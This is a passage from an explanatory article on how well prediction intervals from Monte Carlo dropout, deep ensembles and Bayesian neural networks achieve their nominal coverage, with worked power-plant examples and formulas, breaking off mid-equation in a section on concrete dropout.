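# Calibration of neural-network prediction intervals: how dropout, ensembles and Bayesian networks miscover in practice

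## What a 95% prediction interval promises

A prediction interval is a range of values that should contain a future observation with a stated probability, most often 95%. Engineers, forecasters and doctors use these intervals because a single predicted number doesn't show how far off it might be. A neural network used for regression, which means predicting a quantity, normally returns only a single number. The usual methods for getting an interval from a network are Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks. A method is well calibrated if its 95% intervals contain the observed value about 95% of the time.

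The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Combined Cycle Power Plant* (2014) contains 9,568 hourly records from 2006 to 2011, from a plant running gas and steam turbines together at full load. Each record gives the air temperature, air pressure, relative humidity, exhaust vacuum and electrical output, which ranged from 420 to 496 megawatts (MW). An engineer might train a network on most of these records to predict output from the other four numbers. For a new hour, the network predicts 455 MW, with a 95% interval from 447 to 463 MW. If the 95% label is right, then over many new hours, each with its own interval, the actual output will fall inside the interval about 95% of the time. The label describes the procedure over many hours, so one miss doesn't show that the label is wrong.

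### The average output and the next output

An observed output can be written as

$$y = f(x) + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ stands for the four inputs, $f(x)$ is the average output at those inputs, and $\varepsilon$ is noise: the scatter that comes from sensor error, wear in the turbines and everything else the four inputs leave out. A range for $f(x)$ is a confidence interval. A range for the next $y$ is a prediction interval. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, concentrate on prediction for a practical reason: anyone can check a prediction interval against the next observation, whereas nobody ever observes the true function.

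A confidence interval and a prediction interval can differ greatly in width. Suppose $N$ past hours had identical inputs, and their outputs scatter normally around $f(x)$ with a known standard deviation $\sigma$ of 4 MW. The mean of the $N$ outputs estimates $f(x)$, and the 95% confidence interval is that mean plus or minus $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. The next output will differ from the mean because the mean is slightly off, with variance $\sigma^2/N$, and because the new output has its own noise, with variance $\sigma^2$. These errors are independent, so their variances add, and the 95% prediction interval is the mean plus or minus $1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{1+1/N}$.

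| Past hours at these inputs | 95% interval for the average output | 95% interval for the next hour's output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ± 3.92 MW | ± 8.77 MW |
| 100 | ± 0.78 MW | ± 7.88 MW |
| 10,000 | ± 0.08 MW | ± 7.84 MW |

With more data, the confidence interval shrinks towards zero width, while the prediction interval shrinks only towards ± 7.84 MW, which is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the noise. After 100 hours, ± 0.78 MW is a valid 95% confidence interval for the average, but used as a prediction interval it would contain the next hour's output only about 15% of the time.

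The confusion appears even in work on this subject. *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2020) gives a formula for the prediction interval of a simple linear regression that omits the 1 under the square root, which makes it the interval for the average. The paper's measurements seem unaffected. Its linear-regression intervals for the power plant are roughly twenty times as wide as the printed formula would give with several thousand training records, so the calculation evidently included the noise.

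### Coverage and width

To see whether intervals live up to their label, one takes $n$ records that played no part in training, computes an interval from $L_i$ to $U_i$ for each, and counts:

$$\text{empirical coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{L_i \le y_i \le U_i\} \qquad\quad \text{average width} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (U_i - L_i)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the outcome lies inside its interval and 0 otherwise. The stated 95% is the nominal coverage. Empirical coverage below 95% is undercoverage, and anything above it is overcoverage. Much of the literature abbreviates empirical coverage as PICP and mean interval width as MPIW, as *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning* (2018) does.

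Coverage alone doesn't make a prediction interval useful, because a wide enough interval contains every outcome. An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity does, and so does the range from 420 to 496 MW for every record in the power-plant data, which an engineer could quote whatever the temperature. Useless intervals can even reach exactly 95% coverage if they are infinite for 19 hours out of every 20, picked at random, and empty for the remaining hour. *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning* therefore aims for the smallest average width among intervals whose coverage reaches the nominal level.

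Width also needs a scale, since 16 MW means little to someone who does not know the plant. Kompa and colleagues express it in standard deviations of the outcome in the training data. On that scale, a forecaster who ignores the inputs and always quotes the overall mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations gives intervals of width 3.92, which cover about 95% of outcomes if the outcomes are roughly normal. Linear regression on the power-plant data reached 96% coverage at a width of 1.05, so using the weather and vacuum measurements cut the width to about a quarter with no loss of coverage.

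### Coverage on average and coverage at a given input

A figure of 95% over all test records can hide large differences among them. Split the hours into a cool half and a hot half, and suppose that the intervals contain 99% of the outputs in cool hours and 91% in hot hours. The average is

$$0.5 \times 99\% + 0.5 \times 91\% = 95\%$$

so the overall check comes out perfect, while an operator who cares about summer afternoons gets nearly twice as many misses as the label allows. It takes little to produce such a split. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3.0 MW in cool hours and 4.6 MW in hot ones, a constant interval of ± 7.8 MW gives just these two figures.

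Coverage averaged over all inputs is marginal coverage. Coverage at one particular input, or within one group of inputs, is conditional coverage. For a nominal level of 95%, writing $C(x)$ for the interval at input $x$, the two requirements are:

$$\text{marginal: } P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 0.95 \qquad\quad \text{conditional: } P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 0.95 \ \text{ for every } x$$

Coverage across all patients can be very different from coverage within a subgroup. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient the likely range of their blood pressure after treatment with a drug. The doctor could be right for 95% of all patients and still be wrong for every patient under 25, provided the ranges for older patients were right often enough to make up the difference.

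Conditional coverage is desirable, but no method can guarantee it for every input without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that, when inputs vary continuously, a method with such a guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input. This is because, without assuming some smoothness, nothing rules out a sudden jump in the outcomes at any given input. Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Intervals with 99.5% marginal coverage meet this requirement crudely. They miss 0.5% of all cases, and even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method does essentially better than these very wide intervals.

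Coverage within a group is achievable if the group is large and fixed in advance, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a book on a method that guarantees marginal coverage. The book also points out that marginal coverage averages over the training data, so a 95% guarantee does not rule out an unlucky training set after which nearly every later interval misses. An engineer has only one trained network, so its coverage on new records matters more than the average over networks that other training sets would have produced.

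### Noise variance and model variance

The width of an interval should reflect both sources of error in the table above, the noise in the next outcome and the uncertainty about the function. With a neural network the function depends on the weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and many different settings of the weights may fit the records about equally well. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights and $D$ for the training data. The law of total variance then gives

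$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{noise variance}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \theta]\big)}_{\text{model variance}}$$

where $\theta$ varies over the plausible settings. Suppose that three networks predict average outputs of 452, 455 and 458 MW for the same hour, and put the variance of the noise at 15, 16 and 17 (in MW squared). The noise variance is the mean of the last three numbers, 16. The model variance is the variance of the three predicted averages, 6. The total is 22, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.7 MW. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) splits the predictions of Bayesian neural networks in this way.

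Much of the literature calls the noise aleatoric uncertainty and the model variance epistemic uncertainty. More training data reduces only the model variance. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates noise with a person who measures a table repeatedly with a ruler, where each reading is as noisy as the one before. Model variance should be large where training records are sparse. For the power plant, this would include an hour at 42 °C, since the hottest hour on record was 37 °C. Whether a given method actually widens its intervals there has to be tested.

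Noise is irreducible only relative to the chosen inputs and model, as Haußmann and colleagues point out. A fifth sensor at the plant might explain part of what now looks like scatter. Model variance also does not capture errors that all the plausible networks share. If each network predicts output 5 MW too low on humid days, their predictions agree, so the model variance is small, and a correct estimate of the noise does not make up for the error. Haußmann and colleagues class this as model bias, and more data of the same kind will not remove it.

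### What a Bayesian 95% means

Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before seeing any data, and update it with the data to obtain the posterior. Averaging the predictions over the posterior gives a distribution for the next outcome, and a range that holds 95% of that distribution is a Bayesian 95% interval, also called a credible interval. As *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains, this probability is conditional on the data already seen, under the chosen prior and model. Frequentist coverage is the long-run frequency with which the intervals contain the outcome when the procedure is repeated on new data, and for a Bayesian 95% interval it need not equal 95%.

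Bayesian credible intervals do often come close to their stated coverage. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) cites a 1966 result by Hartigan that the long-run coverage of a 95% credible interval for a single parameter differs from 95% by at most a constant divided by the sample size. For prediction, *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (Fong and Holmes, 2021) states that Bayesian prediction is well calibrated when the model is true, but that its intervals may cover poorly when it is not.

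These reassurances don't apply well to neural networks. The large-sample theorems need far more data than parameters, and in *Position*, Melev and Kauermann (2025) point out that modern networks usually have at least as many weights as training examples. The prior then still strongly influences the result, and there is no clear guidance on how to choose one. To show the effect, they fitted linear regressions with 20 coefficients to 30 observations under 21 different priors. The true coefficients came from a distribution centred at zero. Nominal 90% intervals covered less than 90% under every prior, and coverage dropped to about 50% when the prior was centred far from zero.

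The 50% comes from priors that nobody would choose deliberately, so it is best read as a measure of sensitivity to the prior. The shortfall near zero is more surprising, because the prior there was centred correctly and somewhat wider than the distribution of the true coefficients, so an exact Bayesian calculation should cover at least 90% on average. The small number of runs (ten) or the numerical approximation may explain the gap.

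Nobody can compute the exact posterior over a real network's weights, and Haußmann and colleagues warn that the approximations in use may leave credible intervals miscalibrated even with unlimited data. The coverage of a Bayesian network's intervals therefore needs to be measured, as it does for any other method.

### Three ways to get an interval from a network

Monte Carlo dropout repeats a trained network's prediction many times, switching off a new random selection of units each time, and estimates uncertainty from the variation among the results. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights and estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among their predictions. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution in place of each fixed weight and averages its predictions over an approximation to the posterior.

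All three methods are judged by how often the true value falls inside the interval. On the power-plant data, Kompa and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals covered 40% of the outcomes for an ensemble and 43% for dropout, compared with 96% for linear regression. They built the ensemble and dropout intervals from the spread of the networks' predictions alone, without adding noise variance.

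## Turning several network predictions into one interval

Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks all give several predictions for the same input: one for each dropout mask, each trained network or each draw from the approximate posterior. Call each of these a member, and let $M$ be the number of members. Whichever method produced them, the steps to a 95% prediction interval at an input $x$ are the same:

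1. Run $x$ through every member and record the predicted means $\mu_1(x), \dots, \mu_M(x)$.
2. Record a noise variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$ for each member, or use one constant for all of them.
3. Average the predicted means to get the centre of the interval, $\bar\mu(x)$.
4. Compute the variance of the predicted means around that centre (the model variance) and add the average noise variance.
5. Go 1.96 total standard deviations down and up from the centre.

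In symbols, the total variance is

$$s^2(x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)^2}_{\text{model variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{noise variance}}$$

and the interval is $\bar\mu(x) \pm 1.96\, s(x)$. This is the law of total variance, with an average over $M$ members in place of the average over all plausible weights. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, use it for dropout, and Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, use it for ensembles, with five networks as their default.

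Lightning UQ Box's *Theory Guide*, the manual of a software library for uncertainty estimates, gives the formula for all three methods, but with a misprint. For Bayesian networks that also predict the noise in the data, the guide sums the noise variances without dividing by the number of weight samples. With 50 samples, that would make the noise variance 50 times too large and the interval up to about seven times too wide.

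### Where the noise variance comes from

The simplest choice is one constant for all inputs. An engineer can estimate it by averaging the squared prediction errors on labelled records that were set aside. The deep ensembles of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had a root mean squared error of 4.11 MW on test records from the power-plant data, so their average squared error was about 16.9 MW².

That average contains the noise in the outcomes and also the error in the predicted means. The model variance is there to represent the error in the means, so its average over the $n$ held-out records has to come off first, or the interval counts it twice:

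$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-\bar\mu(x_i)\big)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{model variance at } x_i)$$

With this constant, the total variance averaged over the held-out records equals their average squared error. If the members agree too closely, the subtraction removes too little, and the larger constant makes up the difference on average. The records must be held out because a network fits its training records more closely than new ones, so training errors would underestimate the noise.

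A constant noise level can't match noise that changes with the input, so in the earlier power-plant example the intervals come out too wide in cool hours and too narrow in hot ones. In a Bayesian network, the assumed noise level also affects the posterior. Lightning UQ Box lets the user fix the noise level in advance or learn it along with the weights.

The usual alternative is a network with two outputs, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. No record comes with a variance label, so the network has to learn the variance from the size of its own errors. It does so by minimising the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which, leaving out a constant, is

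$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\frac{\big(y_n-\mu(x_n)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2(x_n)} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x_n)\right]$$

Suppose the squared error on a record is 4. A predicted variance of 1 gives a loss of 2.00, a variance of 4 gives 1.19, and a variance of 16 gives 1.51. The loss is smallest when the predicted variance equals the squared error. A network that treats similar inputs alike can't match every error separately, so it learns the average squared error around each input, which estimates the noise variance there.

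A variance must be positive, but a raw network output can be any number. Kendall and Gal therefore have the network predict $\log\sigma^2$. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues pass the output through $\log(1+e^z)$, which is always positive, and add a small constant such as $10^{-6}$.

Dividing by $\sigma^2$ in this loss reduces the influence of records with high predicted variance. Kendall and Gal count this as a benefit because it makes training more robust to wrong labels. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mention a risk of overfitting. If a network is flexible enough to pass close to every training outcome, its training errors are near zero, and the loss then pushes the predicted variance towards zero too, however noisy new outcomes will be.

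One way to predict the mean and variance separately is to train an ensemble to predict the means, freeze it, and then train another network on the same loss to predict only the variance. *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2021) describes this design, which comes from earlier work by Khosravi and colleagues. All of these versions assume that outcomes are normally distributed around the mean, and the variance output can be misleading when the data are skewed.

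### Four intervals from the same five networks

Suppose five networks predict means of 10.2, 9.8, 10.5, 9.9 and 10.1 for one input, and each predicts a noise variance of 1. The average of the means is 10.1. The squared deviations are 0.01, 0.09, 0.16, 0.04 and 0, which average 0.06. Adding the noise variance gives a total variance of 1.06. The table compares four ways of building a 95% interval. The last column is calculated for outcomes that are normally distributed around 10.1 with variance 1.

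| Construction | Interval | Outcomes inside |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the five means | 9.8 to 10.5 | 26% |
| Centre ± 1.96 × √0.06 | 9.6 to 10.6 | 37% |
| Centre ± 1.96 × √1.06 | 8.1 to 12.1 | 96% |
| Quantiles of the Gaussian mixture | 8.1 to 12.1 | 96% |

The two narrow intervals are spread-only, meaning they include the disagreement among the members but not the noise. At best they are ranges for the average outcome at $x$. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) calls the spread-only construction naive.

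This mistake explains much of the poor coverage that Kompa and colleagues measured on the power-plant data. They trained 40 ordinary networks and took the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the predictions. For dropout, they made 200 predictions per record and discarded the top and bottom 2.5%. More networks would not have helped, because the quantiles would only have converged to the range of the predicted means.

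Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already measured this problem on a large dataset for predicting a song's release year. They trained five networks on squared error and used only the variance of the networks' predictions to measure uncertainty. The resulting 80% intervals contained 20% of the outcomes. If the errors were roughly normal, the standard deviation of the predictions was about a fifth of what 80% coverage required. Intervals from networks trained to predict a variance as well had close to nominal coverage at every level from 10% to 90%.

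They also scored both designs by the Gaussian negative log-likelihood on test records, where lower is better. On the power-plant data:

| Design | Root mean squared error (MW) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 5 networks, spread only | 4.08 | 35.78 |
| 10 networks, spread only | 4.07 | 22.04 |
| 1 network with a variance output | 4.10 | 2.82 |
| 5 networks with a variance output | 4.11 | 2.79 |

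All four designs predict the output about equally well, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the missing noise. On test records that resemble the training data, most of the gain in likelihood comes from the variance output, and four more networks add little. In a small artificial example, the same researchers found that the ensemble helped most far from the training points.

Spread-only intervals do less harm when the data have little noise. On simulated data about a naval propulsion plant, the ten-network spread-only ensemble scored −5.85 and the five networks with variance outputs scored −5.63, a difference within the variation between test splits. The model variance may therefore be enough when a network is trained to imitate a deterministic simulation, provided that variance reflects the network's actual errors.

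A method's name in a software package may not show whether its intervals include noise variance. In Lightning UQ Box's guide, the regression methods called "Deep Ensembles" and "MC-Dropout" return only the spread of the predictions. The versions that add noise variance have the suffix "GMM", for Gaussian mixture model. Someone judging another team's intervals should therefore ask which formula produced them, even if the team says it used a deep ensemble.

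### The Gaussian shortcut and the mixture

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat an ensemble as a mixture of normal distributions. Simulating an outcome from the mixture means picking a member at random and drawing from a normal distribution with that member's mean and variance. The total variance is the variance of this mixture. The mixture is generally not normal, so going 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean only approximates its central 95% range. The researchers use the normal approximation because it makes quantiles easy to compute.

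The exact lower bound is the value $z$ that solves

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Phi\!\left(\frac{z-\mu_m(x)}{\sigma_m(x)}\right) = 0.025$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The upper bound solves the same equation with 0.975. A computer finds both by trial and error in a fraction of a second. Simulation also works: Schulz and Lerch (2022), in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, draw 1,000 outcomes from the mixture and work from those.

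In the five-network example the shortcut and the mixture agree to within 0.01, because the members' disagreement is small compared with the noise. They part when the disagreement is large:

- Two members predict 7 and 10, each with noise variance 1. The mixture has two humps, and its central 95% range runs from 5.4 to 11.6. The shortcut gives 5.0 to 12.0, which holds 98% of the mixture.
- Four members predict 10 and one predicts 20, again with noise variance 1. The mixture's range is 8.1 to 21.2, while the shortcut gives 3.9 to 20.1. The shortcut reaches far below anything the members consider likely, yet it cuts off 9% of the mixture at the top.

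Lopsided disagreement is therefore a reason to use mixture quantiles and to look at the individual predictions. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for fitting formulas to data, also simulates new outcomes, but slides a window along the sorted values to find the shortest range that holds the required share. This gives the same bounds as cutting 2.5% from each end if the distribution is symmetric with one peak, and a shorter interval with unequal tails if it is lopsided.

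Schulz and Lerch criticise adding the model variance because a mixture of members that disagree is too wide if each member's distribution is already calibrated. They compare the mixture with averaging the members' quantiles. For normal distributions, averaging quantiles gives an interval centred on $\bar\mu(x)$ that extends 1.96 times the average of the members' noise standard deviations each way, so it does not include the model variance.

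They tested both ways of combining networks on simulated data with normal noise that varied with the input, using 6,000 training records, 10,000 test records and 50 repetitions. For networks that output a mean and a variance, single-network intervals covered less than the nominal 90.5%, and both methods raised the coverage. Averaging the quantiles did so without widening the intervals on average, because the combined centre was more accurate. It also closed up to 12.5% of the gap between a single network and the ideal forecast on a score that rewards distributions for being narrow and close to the outcome, while the mixture closed at most 2.5%. When the simulated noise was skewed, the mixture scored better than quantile averaging for these networks, even though its coverage was further above the nominal level.

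These simulations drew test inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs. Quantile averaging is a reasonable choice in that setting, especially when the mixture overcovers on held-out data. But it can't widen an interval merely because the members disagree, so the interval loses any warning their disagreement might give about an unusual input, such as an hour at 42 °C, hotter than any on record at the power plant.

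### How many members it takes

With few members the model variance is itself a rough estimate. Suppose the $M$ predicted means are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and one further draw arrives. The new draw is equally likely to take any of the $M+1$ ranks from lowest to highest. It falls outside the range of the others only if it ranks lowest or highest, so

$$P(\text{range of } M \text{ draws contains a further draw}) = 1-\frac{2}{M+1} = \frac{M-1}{M+1}$$

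Even if there were no noise and the true value behaved like one more member's prediction, the full range of predictions from a five-member ensemble would contain it 4/6, or 67%, of the time.

If the predicted means are roughly normally distributed, the Student-t distribution gives a larger multiplier to use in place of 1.96, which accounts for estimating the standard deviation from only $M$ values. This multiplier depends on $M-1$, the degrees of freedom.

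| Members | Range contains a further draw | Student-t multiplier in place of 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 82% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 90% | 2.09 |
| 40 | 95% | 2.02 |
| 200 | 99% | 1.97 |

These figures also show that having too few predictions explains only a few percentage points of the gap between 95% and the roughly 40% coverage that Kompa and colleagues measured. With the usual interpolation, the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of 40 predictions lie close to the second-lowest and second-highest, and the range between those two contains a further network's prediction about 90% of the time. With 200 dropout predictions and five discarded at each end, the range contains a further prediction 94% of the time.

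To use the multiplier, compute the standard deviation of the predicted means by dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$. In the worked example this gives 0.274. The range for a further draw is then

$$\bar\mu \pm 2.78 \times 0.274 \times \sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}} = 10.1 \pm 0.83$$

compared with ± 0.48 for the spread-only interval with 1.96, which would contain a further draw only about 82% of the time. The square root allows for the error in the average of the five. Some published versions omit it. *FarSky* (2026), a system that forecasts sunlight within the hour, can afford only a limited number of runs of its generative model, so it multiplies the standard deviation of the runs by the Student-t value alone.

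The larger multiplier should apply only to the spread part. The noise variance is usually estimated from hundreds or thousands of records, so 1.96 is suitable for it. Applying 2.78 to the whole standard deviation in the worked example would give 7.2 to 13.0, an interval that holds 99.6% of the outcomes. In *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022) model the noise as normal and the uncertainty about the function as a scaled Student-t variable, then combine the two by simulation. Applying this method to the worked example, with the spread part calculated above, means drawing many pairs of values, one from each distribution, adding each pair and taking the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the sums. The result is about 10.1 ± 2.13, compared with ± 2.02 for the plain total-variance interval.

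The correction is small in this example because noise makes up most of the total variance. It is larger where the members disagree by as much as the noise or more, which tends to happen when training data are scarce. In Schulz and Lerch's simulations, most of the improvement from combining networks came from the first ten, and using more than twenty helped little.

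## How wide dropout and deep ensembles make the interval

An interval built to contain one more member's prediction covers the truth at the stated rate only if the truth behaves like such a prediction. In Monte Carlo dropout, the members differ by a random mask, and the user chooses how many units it removes. In a deep ensemble, they differ by their random starting weights and the order of the training records. Neither kind of variation has to match the error in the prediction.

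### Keeping dropout on at prediction time

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. At each training step it sets a random selection of a network's units to zero, each with probability $r$, the dropout rate. Users normally turn the masks off after training and scale the weights to compensate. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving them on:

1. Train the network with dropout before every layer of weights, and with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.
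2. For a new input, run the trained network many times with a new random mask each time.
3. Combine the outputs into a mean and a total variance as described above, with one constant noise variance for all inputs.

The method became popular because it works on any network already trained with dropout. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 forward passes for their plots and found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

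They justified the procedure with variational inference, which replaces a posterior that can't be computed with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. In the family they chose, columns of each weight matrix are randomly set to zero, as they are by a dropout mask. They showed that ordinary dropout training with weight decay searches this family for an approximation to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts a probability distribution on functions. On this interpretation, each masked pass uses one draw from the approximate posterior.

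The same argument gives a formula for the noise variance, written here as $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the noise precision:

$$\tau = \frac{(1-r)\,l^2}{2N\lambda} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{noise variance} = \frac{2N\lambda}{(1-r)\,l^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training records, $\lambda$ is the weight decay, and $l$ is the prior length-scale. A larger $l$ favours smoother functions. The formula can give a misleading noise variance if the weight decay was chosen for other reasons. With $r = 0.1$, $l = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, it gives a noise variance of 0.22 for 1,000 records and 2.2 for 10,000, although more records do not make the outcomes noisier. If the outcomes have been rescaled to a variance of 1, the second figure is more than their total variance.

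Gal and Ghahramani used the formula in the other direction, calculating the weight decay from $\tau$ and a fixed $l$. They chose the $\tau$ that gave the best log-likelihood on validation data, so their noise level came from data.

On ten benchmark datasets, dropout had a higher test log-likelihood than two earlier approximations to Bayesian networks. This is weak evidence about the dropout spread, because the noise term can account for most of the score. On the power-plant data, dropout had a root mean squared error of 4.02 MW and a log-likelihood of −2.80. A normal distribution centred on the same predictions, with a constant standard deviation of 4.02 MW and no dropout spread, would score about −2.81.

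### What sets the size of the dropout spread

A one-layer linear model shows what the spread depends on. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, consider a prediction that is the sum of $K$ weights, where dropout removes each weight with probability $r$. Let $d_k$ equal 1 if weight $k$ stays and 0 if it goes:

$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k w_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(f) = r(1-r)\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^2$$

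Dropout training tends to make the weights equal. If they all equal $w$, the mean of $f$ is $K(1-r)w$ and its variance is $Kr(1-r)w^2$. Training looks for the $w$ with the smallest expected squared error against outcomes that average $\bar y$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big] = \big(K(1-r)w-\bar y\big)^2 + Kr(1-r)w^2 + \text{variance of the outcomes}$$

The variance of the outcomes does not depend on $w$, so it has no effect on the choice. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w = \bar y/(K(1-r)+r)$, and therefore

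$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \frac{K\,r(1-r)\,\bar y^2}{\big(K(1-r)+r\big)^2} \approx \frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{\bar y^2}{K}$$

The spread depends on the dropout rate, the number of units and the size of the target. It does not depend on the noise or the number of training records, so training on ten times as much data does not change it.

Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formula by training such a model with 500 units on 3,200 outcomes that averaged 10. The last column below is calculated from the variance they measured, for normally distributed outcomes.

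| Dropout rate | Standard deviation of the outcomes | Variance of $f$, formula | Variance of $f$, measured | Outcomes inside a spread-only 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.199 | 0.249 | 8% |

Raising the noise variance a hundredfold increased the dropout spread by less than a third. The spread also mismeasures uncertainty about the average outcome. The mean of 3,200 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1 has a variance of about 0.0003, but the measured dropout variance at a rate of 0.2 is almost 200 times that.

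The factor $\bar y^2$ makes the spread depend on where the scale's zero is. If an engineer records power output as the deviation from its average, $\bar y$ becomes zero and this model's spread vanishes. Verdoja and Kyrki saw similar effects in a network with several non-linear layers, trained on noisy outcomes that averaged 0.5 everywhere. When the last layer had a constant term, training set that term to 0.5 and the weights to zero, so the spread disappeared despite the noise. Without the constant term, the spread was the same at every input and grew with the dropout rate. On noise-free curves, the spread was widest where the curve was highest. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely.

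In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) later described the fixed rate as a weakness because it lets a network reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights. To remove the spread completely, the network would need weights of zero, and then it could not fit the data.

### Coverage follows the chosen rate

In simulations, Calvo-Pardo, Mancini and Olmo (2021), in *Ensemble Predictors for Deep Neural Networks*, varied the dropout rate and counted how often the intervals held the outcome. The paper first appeared in 2020 as *Prediction intervals for Deep Neural Networks*. They used 1,200 training records and 300 test records, with five inputs and a network of five hidden units. The noise had a variance of 1. With 70 dropout passes they found:

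| Dropout rate | Mean squared error | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.03 | 96% | 93% |
| 1% | 2.91 | 96% | 92% |
| 5% | 3.83 | 100% | 99% |
| 10% | 3.89 | 99% | 98% |
| 20% | 6.64 | 100% | 100% |

The dropout rate with the smallest error also gave nearly correct coverage. Calvo-Pardo and colleagues conclude that tuning the rate for accuracy is enough, which is the usual defence of dropout intervals.

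That result is less reassuring because they estimated the noise variance as the average squared error on the same 300 test records they used to measure coverage. They did not subtract the dropout variance from that average, so they counted some of the error twice, and a higher dropout rate pushes coverage further above nominal. At very low rates, coverage comes out near 95% because the test errors set the width. In their second simulation, dropout had a mean squared error of 20.2, compared with 3.5 for their own method. Its 95% intervals still covered 96%, but they were about 2.4 times as wide as those from their own method.

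Their own method, extra-neural networks, trains 70 separate networks, each with its own fixed random mask. Its 95% intervals had 96% coverage at every dropout rate, which they present as robustness to the choice of rate. But the interval formula divides the model variance by 70, so the width comes almost entirely from the noise estimate and the rate has little effect on it.

In a study of California house prices, coverage fails in the other direction because the intervals omit the noise. Luna, Luna and Figueiredo, in *Characterizing Monte Carlo Dropout to Quantify Uncertainty in Trained Neural Networks* (2025), trained one large network on 17,000 records with a dropout rate of 0.5, then varied only the rate at prediction time, from 0.1 to 0.9. Their intervals extended 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean. For four sample homes, the intervals contained none of the actual prices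 at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, two at 0.5, and all four at 0.7 and 0.8. Average coverage over the 3,000 test records also rose with the rate, approaching 100%.

That coverage required much wider intervals. For a home worth $500,000, the interval ran from $153,000 to $267,000 at a dropout rate of 0.1, and from about −$9,000 to $600,000 at 0.8. The average prediction was most accurate for rates between 0.4 and 0.6, close to the training rate. Above 0.6, its error grew until it exceeded that of the network with dropout turned off. Raising the rate at prediction time until the coverage looks right can therefore make the predictions less accurate.

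*Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) reports the same trade-off for networks that imitate physics simulations. Raising the dropout rate from 0.01 to 0.20 increased the coverage of nominal 90% intervals from 18% to 43% but lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 94.1%. The paper recommends a rate of 0.05 as a compromise, although the intervals then covered only 25% of outcomes.

### Learning the rate from the data

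Trying many rates is expensive for a large network, especially if each layer has its own. Concrete dropout, the method of Gal and colleagues, learns the rates during training. The difficulty is that a mask made of zeros and ones jumps abruptly, so training has no gradient with which to adjust the rate. Gal and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth approximation. For a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, the degree to which a unit is off is

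$$\tilde z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\Big[\log r-\log(1-r)+\log u-\log(1-u)\Big]\right)$$

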